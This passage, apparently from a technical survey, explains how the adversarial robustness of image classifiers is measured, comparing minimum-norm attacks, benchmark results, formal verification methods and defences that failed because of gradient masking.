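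FMN also needs no starting radius. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the remaining distance by dividing the logit gap by the size of its gradient, similar to the earlier formula for the distance at which one class overtakes another. After that, it shrinks the radius with each success and enlarges it with each failure. The percentage by which it changes the radius falls from 5% or 30% at the start to 0.01% at the end, so the search crosses the boundary in smaller and smaller steps.

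Pintor and colleagues ran FMN on 1,000 test images against three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The table gives median distortions for untargeted and targeted attacks, with the best settings chosen separately for each image. An image the model already misclassifies counts as zero distortion, and a failed attack counts as infinite distortion.

| Norm | Mądry and colleagues' model (trained in ℓ∞) | Model with extra unlabelled images (trained in ℓ∞) | Rony and colleagues' model (trained in ℓ2) |
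|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.032 / 0.055 | 0.040 / 0.063 | 0.024 / 0.037 |
| ℓ2 | 0.61 / 1.03 | 0.69 / 1.21 | 0.91 / 1.38 |
| ℓ1 | 3.04 / 7.07 | 3.43 / 9.40 | 8.26 / 15.24 |
| ℓ0 | 8 / 19 values | 11 / 32 values | 14 / 27 values |

In ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the change needed to reach a chosen class was 1.5 to 1.8 times as large as the change needed to cause any error. The boundary-following attack described earlier gave a similar ratio of 1.6 in ℓ2. In ℓ1, however, the ratio on Mądry and colleagues' model is 2.3 here but was 1.3 with the earlier attack. Pintor and colleagues also ran the boundary-following attack, and its targeted ℓ1 median was 8.04, compared with 4.5 in the earlier test. The two tests may have used different targets or settings, so it remains uncertain how much harder targeted attacks are in ℓ1.

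### From distances to a curve, and why it is too high

A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for every point. Each distance the minimum-norm attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every budget. FMN, for example, settles at a point on the decision boundary where no small move brings it closer to the original image. An attack can't rule out that another part of the boundary is closer, but mathematical verification can.

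Rony and colleagues' results show how much the bound can depend on the attack. They attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model with DDN, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool. DeepFool is an older method that repeatedly approximates the model as linear and steps to where the boundary would be if the model were linear.

| Attack | Median ℓ2 distortion | Accuracy at ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
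| DeepFool | 0.958 | 64.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.605 | 57.1% |
| DDN | 0.588 | 56.9% |
| Smallest of the three for each image | 0.580 | 56.1% |

Evaluating the model with DeepFool alone would overstate its robust accuracy by more than eight points. Even DDN, the best of the three attacks, missed adversarial examples that one of the others found.

The size of the perturbation found also depends on the attack's settings. When Pintor and colleagues chose the best settings for each image, the boundary-following ℓ0 attack changed a median of 8 values on Mądry and colleagues' model. With one setting for all images, its median rose to 28, while FMN's rose only from 8 to 11. Running only the boundary-following attack with a single setting would have made the model seem more than three times as hard to fool.

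The ℓ∞ median of 0.032 for Mądry and colleagues' model is probably slightly too high as well. AutoAttack breaks 56% of the full test set at 8/255 (0.0314), so the true median over that set must be below 0.0314. Part of the difference may come from Pintor and colleagues' choice of 1,000 images.

### Comparing attacks with equal computation

A new attack usually beats its predecessors in the paper that introduces it, partly because its designers choose the models, the settings and the number of steps. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks under the same conditions. The 2025 version covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the designers' own code, and uses five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. Cinà and colleagues report 815 comparisons in total, but the 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet that they list add up to only 650.

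Every attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one forward pass through the model, which computes the logits, or one backward pass, which computes a gradient. An ordinary gradient step uses one of each, so the limit allows about 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues enforce it by wrapping the model in code that counts the passes. Once an attack has used its queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, which stops further progress without crashing the program. The wrapper also saves the adversarial example with the smallest perturbation, because some implementations return their last attempt even when an earlier one was smaller.

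Fixed-budget attacks such as APGD are run at a series of budgets to search for the smallest one that succeeds. In ℓ∞ the search starts at 1/255 and doubles the budget after each failure or halves it after each success, until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. The search has ten steps, which share the 2,000 queries.

To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any implementation found for each image and draw the curve for those distances. If A is the area under the attack's own curve, A* the area under the best curve, ρ₀ the clean accuracy, and ε₀ the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, then

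$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

The score is 100% for an attack that always finds the best known distance, and 0% for one that finds nothing up to ε₀. For the four cat photographs, the smallest untargeted distances were 5, 7, 6 and 13, which give an area of 7.75. Suppose an attack finds 5, 9 and 8 on the first three and fails on the fourth. Its area up to 13 is 8.75, so its optimality is (13 − 8.75)/(13 − 7.75) = 81%. A failure counts as survival at every budget, which avoids the bias of averaging over successes only. The failure on the fourth photograph doesn't lower the score here, because the comparison stops at 13, which is the best known distance for that photograph.

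These attacks had the highest average optimality on the CIFAR-10 models:

| Norm | Best attack | Next best |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD for ℓ1, 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | Multi-target APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% |

In ℓ∞, fixed-budget attacks with the budget search added did best, even though the search had to divide its queries among ten budgets. FMN was in the top five in the other three norms but not in ℓ∞. Its designers had found that it matched or beat its rivals in most tests, but they compared fewer attacks and tuned each one, whereas AttackBench uses default settings.

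The scores are averages over five CIFAR-10 models, only two of which rely on adversarial training. The others are an ordinary network, a network with a certified defence, and a network with the k-winners-take-all defence, which masks gradients. On the k-winners-take-all network, the best APGD implementation reached 96% optimality in ℓ2 and FMN reached 84%. The AttackBench team includes designers of σ-zero, DDN and FMN, but the common query limit reduces the scope for favouritism, and the code is public.

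Different implementations of the same attack sometimes performed very differently. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD's original code had 90.9% optimality, while the version in the ART library had 25.6%. ART runs the attack from five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try small budgets. On ImageNet, the original APGD code reached only 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while another library's version reached 95.9% and 97.0%. The original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while that library's version uses DLR. Some versions of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough.

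These differences come from defaults and wasted queries, and some of them would shrink with a larger query limit. Cinà and colleagues also announce five programming errors and describe three that make an attack crash:

- The original code of the boundary-following attack stops if any starting image fails to fool the model.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library fails on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes.
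- FMN in the Foolbox library can run past the end of an array when it limits the number of changed values in ℓ0.

Overly large perturbations are harder to notice than a crash. The ART version of APGD in ℓ1 produced perturbations that were far too large, but it still succeeded on 98.8% of images when perturbation size was not limited, so an evaluator could not have detected the problem from the success rate alone.

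### Combining attacks under a query limit

No attack in AttackBench reached 100% optimality, so a combination should do better than any single attack. *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026 by several of the same researchers, works out which attacks to combine when queries are limited. It chooses from seven minimum-norm attacks, including DDN, FMN and a new version of APGD that adjusts its radius as it runs. Each can start from the original image and seek either any misclassification or each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. Most can also start from random points.

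The selection starts with no attacks and, at each step, gives more queries to whichever run would raise the combination's average optimality most per added query. The study ran this selection on 17 models and recorded the combination after 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. It then tested the combinations on 13 other models, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. It used 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models in total, with 1,000 images for each.

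The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models. The middle columns show the number of models on which the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack, over the whole curve and at the standard budget alone. For CIFAR-10, the standard budgets are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞.

| Norm | Whole curve | Standard budget | Mean robust accuracy at standard budget, compared with AutoAttack |
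|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The combination improved on AutoAttack most clearly in ℓ2, where AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples on most of the models. In ℓ∞ at the standard budget, the combination mostly did slightly worse than AutoAttack. Of the eight CIFAR-10 models, it did better on one, tied on four, including one where both attacks left 0% accuracy, and did worse on three, by one, two and five images out of 1,000. It did worse on every non-CIFAR-10 model.

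The whole-curve comparison is somewhat biased towards the combinations. AutoAttack gives a result at only one budget, so the study ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The best known distances also come from the same pool of attacks as the combinations, with none from AutoAttack. In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, many of the differences are 0.1 to 0.3 points of optimality, small enough for these choices to matter. In ℓ2 they are usually between one and three points, so the combinations' advantage there is more convincing.

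The ℓ∞ result may be weaker because the combination includes so few targeted runs. They used only 100 of its 12,000 queries, compared with 4,700 in the ℓ2 combination, and most of the rest went to random restarts. AutoAttack gets nearly all its successes on ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from targeted runs. The selection could have included more of them, but restarts improved the curve more per query, averaged over all budgets and both datasets. Targeted runs could still work better at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which could be tested by replacing some of the restarts with them.

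AutoAttack stops working on an image once it finds a successful attack, so the number of queries it uses depends on the model. At the standard ℓ∞ budget, it used from 192 queries per image on the weakest held-out model to 6,691 on one of the most robust. For a result at a single ℓ∞ budget, it therefore uses fewer queries than the 12,000-query combination, and it is also slightly stronger. For a whole curve of results across budgets, it uses more queries than the combination because it has to run again at every budget.

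All seven attacks in the pool need gradients. Without a gradient-free attack like AutoAttack's Square, the combinations can badly overestimate the robustness of a model with masked gradients.

*Adversarial Frontiers* suggests saving queries by testing a new defence with the 4,000-query combination first. More searching can only lower a measured curve, so if the new model's curve already lies below an established model's 12,000-query curve, the evaluator can reject the new model. The study's example is sound in practice because the two curves are far apart. But the argument isn't conclusive, since a stronger attack might lower the established model's curve even more.

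### What the rest of the curve shows

Robustness curves cross in ℓ2, so a single budget is not enough to rank models. When *Adversarial Frontiers* ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places over the range. Some of these moves reflect only small differences in accuracy. At very small budgets almost every model is near its clean accuracy, and at very large ones nearly all are close to zero, so differences of a few images can reorder them.

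Other crossings are substantial. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the study's model C19, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, has 70.3% robust accuracy, while C9, trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together, has 58.9%. The curves cross at a larger budget, and C9 resists large perturbations so much better that the area under its curve is slightly greater.

In ℓ∞, the study shows only one crossing beyond the standard budget, between two ImageNet models, but its figures for CIFAR-10 imply others. The study also scores each model on its whole curve. The score is the model's mean distance divided by the mean of the largest distances that any model in the pool achieved on each image. The table gives the five models with the highest robust accuracy at 8/255, all trained in ℓ∞.

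| Model | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Whole-curve score |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 67.9% | 83.8 |
| C19 | 67.8% | 83.7 |
| C6 | 66.7% | 87.7 |
| C20 | 64.7% | 79.5 |
| C17 | 62.6% | 81.7 |

C6 is less accurate than C4 and C19 at the usual budget of 8/255 but has the largest area under its curve, so its curve must lie above theirs at other budgets, most likely larger ones. The same is true of C17 compared with C20. C6 trails C4 and C19 by about 1 point at 8/255, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images, but the differences in area are larger. C6 seems to be about as robust as C4 and C19 at 8/255 and more robust at larger budgets.

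Whether that makes C6 the better model depends on which budgets matter. The whole-curve score gives an extra 1/255 of distance the same weight at 30/255 as at 3/255. The leaderboard's limits are meant to exclude changes that would alter an image's true class. The score goes well beyond those limits, so a model can gain by keeping its label on images that a person might no longer recognize. The score also depends on which other models are in the pool. The curve avoids both problems, since readers can compare models over the range that matters for their use.

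### Robustness in one norm and another

A curve describes robustness in one norm only. These are the robust accuracies of six CIFAR-10 models at the standard budgets, as measured by the 12,000-query combinations:

| Model | Trained in | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| C10 | ℓ∞ | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
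| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.3% |

C6 withstands two thirds of attacks in ℓ∞ and nearly as many in ℓ2, but fewer than one in twelve in ℓ1. Its ℓ∞ training changed each value by at most 8 levels out of 255. An ℓ1 budget of 12 allows larger changes, because an attacker can move twelve values across their full range or a few hundred values by more than 8 levels. The same budget spread evenly over all 3,072 values would change each by only about one level, well within the training limit.

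The three budgets aren't equally hard to withstand, so C6 isn't necessarily eight times as robust in ℓ∞ as in ℓ1. Even C8, which was made for ℓ1, keeps only 51.7% there. Comparing models within a column is safer. C10 and C11 make the best pair because both are ResNet-18s from the same paper. Compared with C10, the ℓ2-trained C11 loses 13 points in ℓ∞ but gains 12 in ℓ2 and 39 in ℓ1.

Pintor and colleagues report medians that show the same pattern on older models. In ℓ∞, attacks need a smaller perturbation to fool the ℓ2-trained model from Rony and colleagues than the model from Mądry and colleagues (0.024 compared with 0.032). In the other three norms they need a larger one, for example 8.26 compared with 3.04 in ℓ1.

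An attacker who can choose the norm succeeds on an image if any one of the attacks does. A model's accuracy against such an attacker therefore can't exceed its lowest accuracy in the table. For C6 that is 7.8%, even though C6 is the most robust model in ℓ∞.

Training against several norms at once is a direct response to this problem. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh studied the trade-offs in theory and by experiment. On CIFAR-10, they trained and tested wide residual networks against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of up to 2000/255, or 7.84. Both limits are smaller than those in the table, so the results aren't comparable. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which introduced C9, points out that Tramèr and Boneh don't mention restarting their attacks, and that restarts might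 lower their robust accuracies.

C9 avoids C6's collapse in ℓ1, but its ℓ∞ accuracy is 31 points lower than C6's, and its lowest accuracy is 36.0%. C11, trained in ℓ2 alone, has a minimum of 43.6%, the highest of all 20 CIFAR-10 models. C9 and C11 come from different papers and differ in more than their training norms, so this doesn't show that training in ℓ2 is better. But a model's training norms are a poor guide to its accuracy across several norms, so evaluators have to measure accuracy in each one.

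## What mathematical verification adds

A failed attack leaves open whether an image has an adversarial example within the budget. Verification can settle the question by proving that no allowed change alters the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a verifier, the program that searches for such proofs, has found one. True robust accuracy therefore lies between two measured figures:

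$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

The gap between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack consists of images with neither a proof of robustness nor a known adversarial example. A complete verifier would decide all of them with unlimited time. An incomplete verifier uses approximations and may leave some undecided however long it runs.

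### One question per wrong class

To certify an image x with correct label y, a verifier has to show for every wrong class t that

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\;\bigl(z_y(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta)\bigr) > 0$$

For each wrong class t, the verifier must prove that no allowed change to the image raises the logit of t to the level of the correct class's logit. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes per image, so a certificate needs nine such proofs. A multi-target attack searches against the same nine classes and succeeds if any one search does.

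A proof for one class is also useful on its own. If no perturbation within the budget can raise the model's score for "frog" above its score for "cat" on a given cat image, no targeted attack within that budget can make the model label the image a frog, even if an attack could make it label the image a dog.

Some of the nine proofs usually take little computation. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) first compute rough upper and lower bounds on each logit, then drop every class whose upper bound is below another class's lower bound. On their two CIFAR-10 networks, this removed about seven classes per image before the computationally heavy step began.

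### A network small enough to solve by hand

Most verifiers handle networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Take an invented network in which the attacker can change only one colour value, by an amount δ between −8 and 8 levels. It has two ReLUs, with outputs

$$a = \max(\delta,\,0), \qquad b = \max(\delta-4,\,0)$$

and the "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by 5 − a + 2b. The verifier has to find out whether this gap can fall to zero.

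Mixed-integer programming solves problems in which some variables can take any value and others only whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each ReLU a switch s that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Since the input to the first unit lies between −8 and 8, these conditions describe it exactly:

$$a \ge 0, \quad a \ge \delta, \quad a \le 8s, \quad a \le \delta + 8(1-s), \quad s\in\{0,1\}$$

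With s = 0, the third condition forces a to be zero. With s = 1, the second and fourth force a to equal δ. The other unit gets a similar set of conditions and its own switch, and the solver looks for the smallest gap over all settings of the switches:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible δ | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −8 to 0 | 5 |
| on | off | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| on | on | 4 to 8 | 1 |
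| off | on | none | – |

The gap never falls below 1, so "dog" can't score higher than "cat". If the constant were 3.5 instead of 5, the smallest gap would be −0.5, at δ = 4, and the solver would return that change as an adversarial example. PGD could easily miss it because the gap is constant for every negative δ. Half of all random starts would have a gradient of zero and never move.

### Bounds and branching

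A real network has too many switch settings to try them all. Bound propagation instead computes limits on each unit's output, layer by layer. Its crudest version, interval arithmetic, uses only the ranges of a (0 to 8) and b (0 to 4), which gives a lower bound on the gap of 5 − 8 + 0 = −3. This bound is correct but useless, because it combines a = 8 with b = 0, although b is 4 when δ = 8.

Linear bounds keep track of how the units depend on the image. For every allowed δ, a is at most (δ + 8)/2 and b is at least (δ − 4)/4. Substituting these gives

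$$5 - \frac{\delta+8}{2} + 2\cdot\frac{\delta-4}{4} = -1$$

This is closer to the true minimum of 1 but still doesn't prove anything. In general, the linear bound depends on the image, and its minimum is its value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula at every layer because a graphics processor can evaluate it for many units at once.

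If the bound is too weak, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one with a chosen ReLU off and one with it on. In the example, when the first unit is off, both outputs are zero and the gap is 5. When it is on, a is exactly δ, b is at least (δ − 4)/2, and the gap is at least 5 − δ + (δ − 4) = 1. The gap is positive in both cases, so one split completes the proof. This procedure, called branch and bound, is the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the annual competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

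### Why large adversarially trained networks are out of reach

The solver needs a binary variable only for each ReLU that could be either on or off within the perturbation budget. Tjeng and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-10 network has 6,244 ReLUs, of which about 371 per image were undecided at a budget of 2/255. That leaves 2³⁷¹ combinations, but good bounds eliminate nearly all of them. For more than half the images the solver didn't have to branch, while the hardest image took 51,010 search steps.

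Training affects the number of undecided units as much as size does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks of identical design for handwritten digits, one trained to make proofs easy and one adversarially trained. The adversarially trained network had 546 undecided units per image, compared with 121 for the other, and the rough limits eliminated only three wrong classes, compared with six or seven. Verification took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5. PGD training teaches a network to classify attacked images correctly but does nothing to keep the verifier's limits tight.

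Better algorithms have extended what verifiers can prove. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that reuses results from one branch in the others. If it has proved the case in which two particular units are both off, it requires at least one of them to be on in every other branch. With this addition, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of at most 168 provable cases on a set of CIFAR-100 networks. These networks had millions of parameters, too many for mixed-integer solvers to help.

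The verification tasks in the 2026 competition are still modest. Its CIFAR-10 transformers, for example, have two or three layers and about 60% clean accuracy, and the perturbation budget is 1/255 instead of the usual 8/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, left out images that a simple bound can already certify, so the results are not certified accuracies.

A proof also depends on the program that produced it. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so different software running the same network can assign different classes to an image very close to the decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues accept a counterexample as refuting another program's proof only if the change to the image is strictly within the budget and a fixed reference program confirms the error without any tolerance. A wrong answer loses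 150 points, while a right one earns 10.

### Networks with both bounds

For some CIFAR-10 networks, verification can show that an attack's estimate of robust accuracy is close to the true value. The small five-layer network on RobustBench has 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 32.24% certified accuracy at 8/255. Of the 4,473 test images it classifies correctly, AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for 1,209 and the verifier certifies 3,224, leaving 40 undecided. AutoAttack therefore overstates this network's robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

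The next table adds results from Tjeng and colleagues, converted from error rates to accuracies, and from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). The attack column gives the lowest accuracy any search in the study reached.

| Network | Budget | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues, small convolutional | 2/255 | 60.86% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
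| Tjeng and colleagues, residual | 8/255 | 27.07% | 22.71% | 22.40% |
| Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, trained for proofs | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| The same method | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Same design, adversarially trained | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Same design, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |

On Tjeng and colleagues' networks, the attack figures come from the mixed-integer solver, which found every error that PGD found and more. PGD alone left accuracies of 51.77% and 23.48%, so it missed adversarial examples for 161 and 77 of the 10,000 images. PGD can miss many more. On a digit classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, it left 60.78% accuracy, while the exact figure was 51.02%.

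Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD fails most often on images whose minimum distortion is just below the budget, where few starting points lead to an adversarial example. They point out that someone could train a network so that as many images as possible have a minimum distortion just below the budget, which would make the network look robust to PGD without being robust.

The last four rows of the table compare two ways of training the same seven-layer design. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma first train a network adversarially, then train a second network to match its outputs while keeping the interval bounds tight. At 8/255, the second network's accuracy is 20 points lower than the first's on clean images and 5 points lower under AutoAttack, but almost all of its remaining robustness is proved.

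The "about 0%" for the adversarially trained networks is a rough estimate based on the first ten images. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each and certified none. AutoAttack fails on 42% of images at 8/255, so only about four of the ten could have been certified at all. After four failures, it is unlikely that the verifier could certify most of the images that survive AutoAttack within that time, but it might certify a fifth of them.

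These networks also have lower certified accuracy at 8/255 than the best available. *SortNet*, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches 40.39% in the same comparison, and *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the undisputed leaders at this budget. If no logit can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value, an image is certified without a search whenever the correct class leads the runner-up by more than 2ε. Even so, SortNet's certified accuracy is below the 44.04% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' 2018 model keeps under AutoAttack.

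A small gap between attacked and certified accuracy means that a network's robust accuracy is known precisely, but that accuracy may still be low. A network that answers "cat" to every image has 10% clean, attacked and certified accuracy, so its gap is zero.

### Exact minimum distortions

Verification can also measure how far an attack's perturbations are from the smallest possible ones. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this for a digit classifier with three layers of 24 units. They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten images, giving 90 problems. For each problem, they found an adversarial example with Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used a complete verifier to check whether a closer one existed. They repeated the check, halving the remaining interval each time, until they had located the minimum distance to within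 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale.

In ℓ∞, the verifier finished 38 of the 90 problems on an ordinarily trained network and 81 on an adversarially trained one. On both networks, the attack's distances were about 12% too large on average, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. At a fixed budget of 8/255, an attack that always returned changes 12% too large would fail on every image with a minimum distortion between about 7.1/255 and 8/255, and those images would be wrongly counted as robust.

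The study also gives the most direct proof that adversarial training works, at least on a tiny network. On the 35 problems that the verifier finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because the verifier proved these minimums, no future attack can change this result. For 7 of the 35 problems, however, adversarial training reduced the minimum, by 13% on average.

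The factor of 4.2 may be too high for the full set, because the problems the verifier finished on the ordinary network tended to have close adversarial examples. Over all 90 problems, the smallest distances found averaged 0.061 for the ordinary network and 0.203 for the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3. Those averages are only upper bounds because they include unfinished searches.

Carlini and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was easier to verify than an ordinarily trained one. This doesn't conflict with Tjeng and colleagues' finding that adversarial training made verification harder than training designed for proofs did. Carlini and colleagues had no explanation for their result. They checked whether the adversarially trained network switched fewer ReLUs between an image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference.

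### From small networks to the leaderboard

The 0.4-point gap on the five-layer network is good evidence that AutoAttack misses few adversarial examples on networks of that kind, but this doesn't necessarily hold for the leading models. Training a network to be verifiable keeps most of its ReLUs fixed on or off within the perturbation budget, so the network is close to linear there. This makes robustness easier to prove, and it also lets a multi-target attack find almost all the adversarial examples that exist.

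Small adversarially trained networks are a better guide. Zhou, Brix and colleagues tested four on CIFAR-10, in two designs (A and B), at a perturbation size of 2/255. The reported percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that they used 200 images.

| Network | Certified by an earlier method | Certified by the new method | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
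| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

On three of the networks, at most 1.5% of images remain undecided. On CNN-B-Adv, the earlier method left about 35 images undecided, and the new one certified a net 14 more. The attacks had failed on those images because no adversarial example existed within the allowed perturbation, which the earlier verifier couldn't prove. But a better verifier settles the images with the easiest proofs first, so the about 21 still undecided are more likely to include errors that the attacks missed.

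No comparable lower bound exists for the large models at the top of the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues left certified accuracy out of RobustBench because certificates often greatly underestimate the robustness of models that weren't trained with certification in mind. None of the leading model's 73.71% robust accuracy has been proved so far. The figure could still be accurate, since the adversarially trained seven-layer network also has almost no provable robustness, even though its architecture can clearly be robust when trained differently. The case for the leading models therefore rests on the strength and variety of the attacks they have withstood.

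## Defences that failed when tested again

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because something in the model keeps the attack from finding adversarial examples that exist. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later tests showed to be ineffective. For some of these, the reported accuracy under attack was about 50%, but it fell below 1% under a better attack.

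### Gradient masking

The most common cause of these failures is gradient masking, which leaves adversarial examples in place but stops gradients from leading to them. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an ordinary network whose logits are rounded extremely finely. Its predictions stay practically the same, so it is as easy to fool as before. But a tiny change to a pixel no longer changes the rounded logits, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker can avoid this problem by leaving out the rounding during the search.

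Tramèr and colleagues found an accidental version of this trick in a published defence, which applied an exponential and then a logarithm to its outputs. The two operations cancel mathematically, but in computer arithmetic they made the gradients unstable. The researchers broke the defence by removing both operations.

Nonzero gradients can also mislead. On a jagged loss surface, a gradient is valid only very close to the image. If a model adds random noise to its input, the gradient from one run may not apply to the next.

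An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Two techniques cover many cases. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real model forward, but when computing the gradient it uses a smooth stand-in for any component that has no useful gradient. For a component that cleans up the image, the stand-in is often the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness in the defence by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

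### Warning signs

One warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one, as Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, did on the k-winners-take-all defence. The white-box attack has more information, so if it does worse, it has probably followed bad gradients.

This check needs an effective black-box attack, but it can be a simple one. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, tested one that makes random changes to the image, shifting all the pixels in a small square tile together, and keeps a change if it raises the loss. The attack doubles the typical size of its changes after a success and divides it by about 1.19 after a failure, so the size holds steady when one try in five succeeds. On an ordinary ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 97.3% of images within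 10,000 queries.

Transfer attacks are usually a weaker check. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can seldom disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Transfer attacks work much better when the attacker can build them using a nearly identical model.

An attack that fails even with a very large budget is another warning sign. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model must give that image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The paper that proposed the defence with the cancelling operations reported nearly 40% at this budget, so its attack must have missed adversarial examples for almost 30% of images, if not more.

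If extra steps don't improve an attack, that can also be a sign of masking. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on k-winners-take-all for 400 steps instead of the original 40, the loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A lack of improvement is ambiguous by itself, because extra steps also stop helping once an attack on a truly robust model has converged. In this case, the erratic loss made masking the more likely explanation.

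### Three cases from the leaderboard

RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack. For three kinds of defence, the two figures differ by more than two points. The last column gives this lowest accuracy for the adversarially trained model that each defence modifies.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Model without the defence |
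|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE on a WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | – |

MeanSparse adds a filter to a trained network without changing its weights. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, ran the training images through the network and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a set of internal values that the network computes in the same way at every position in the image. For a chosen constant α, the filter replaces any value a that is close to its channel's mean:

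$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The idea was that small variations around the mean tell the network little about the class but are useful to an attacker.

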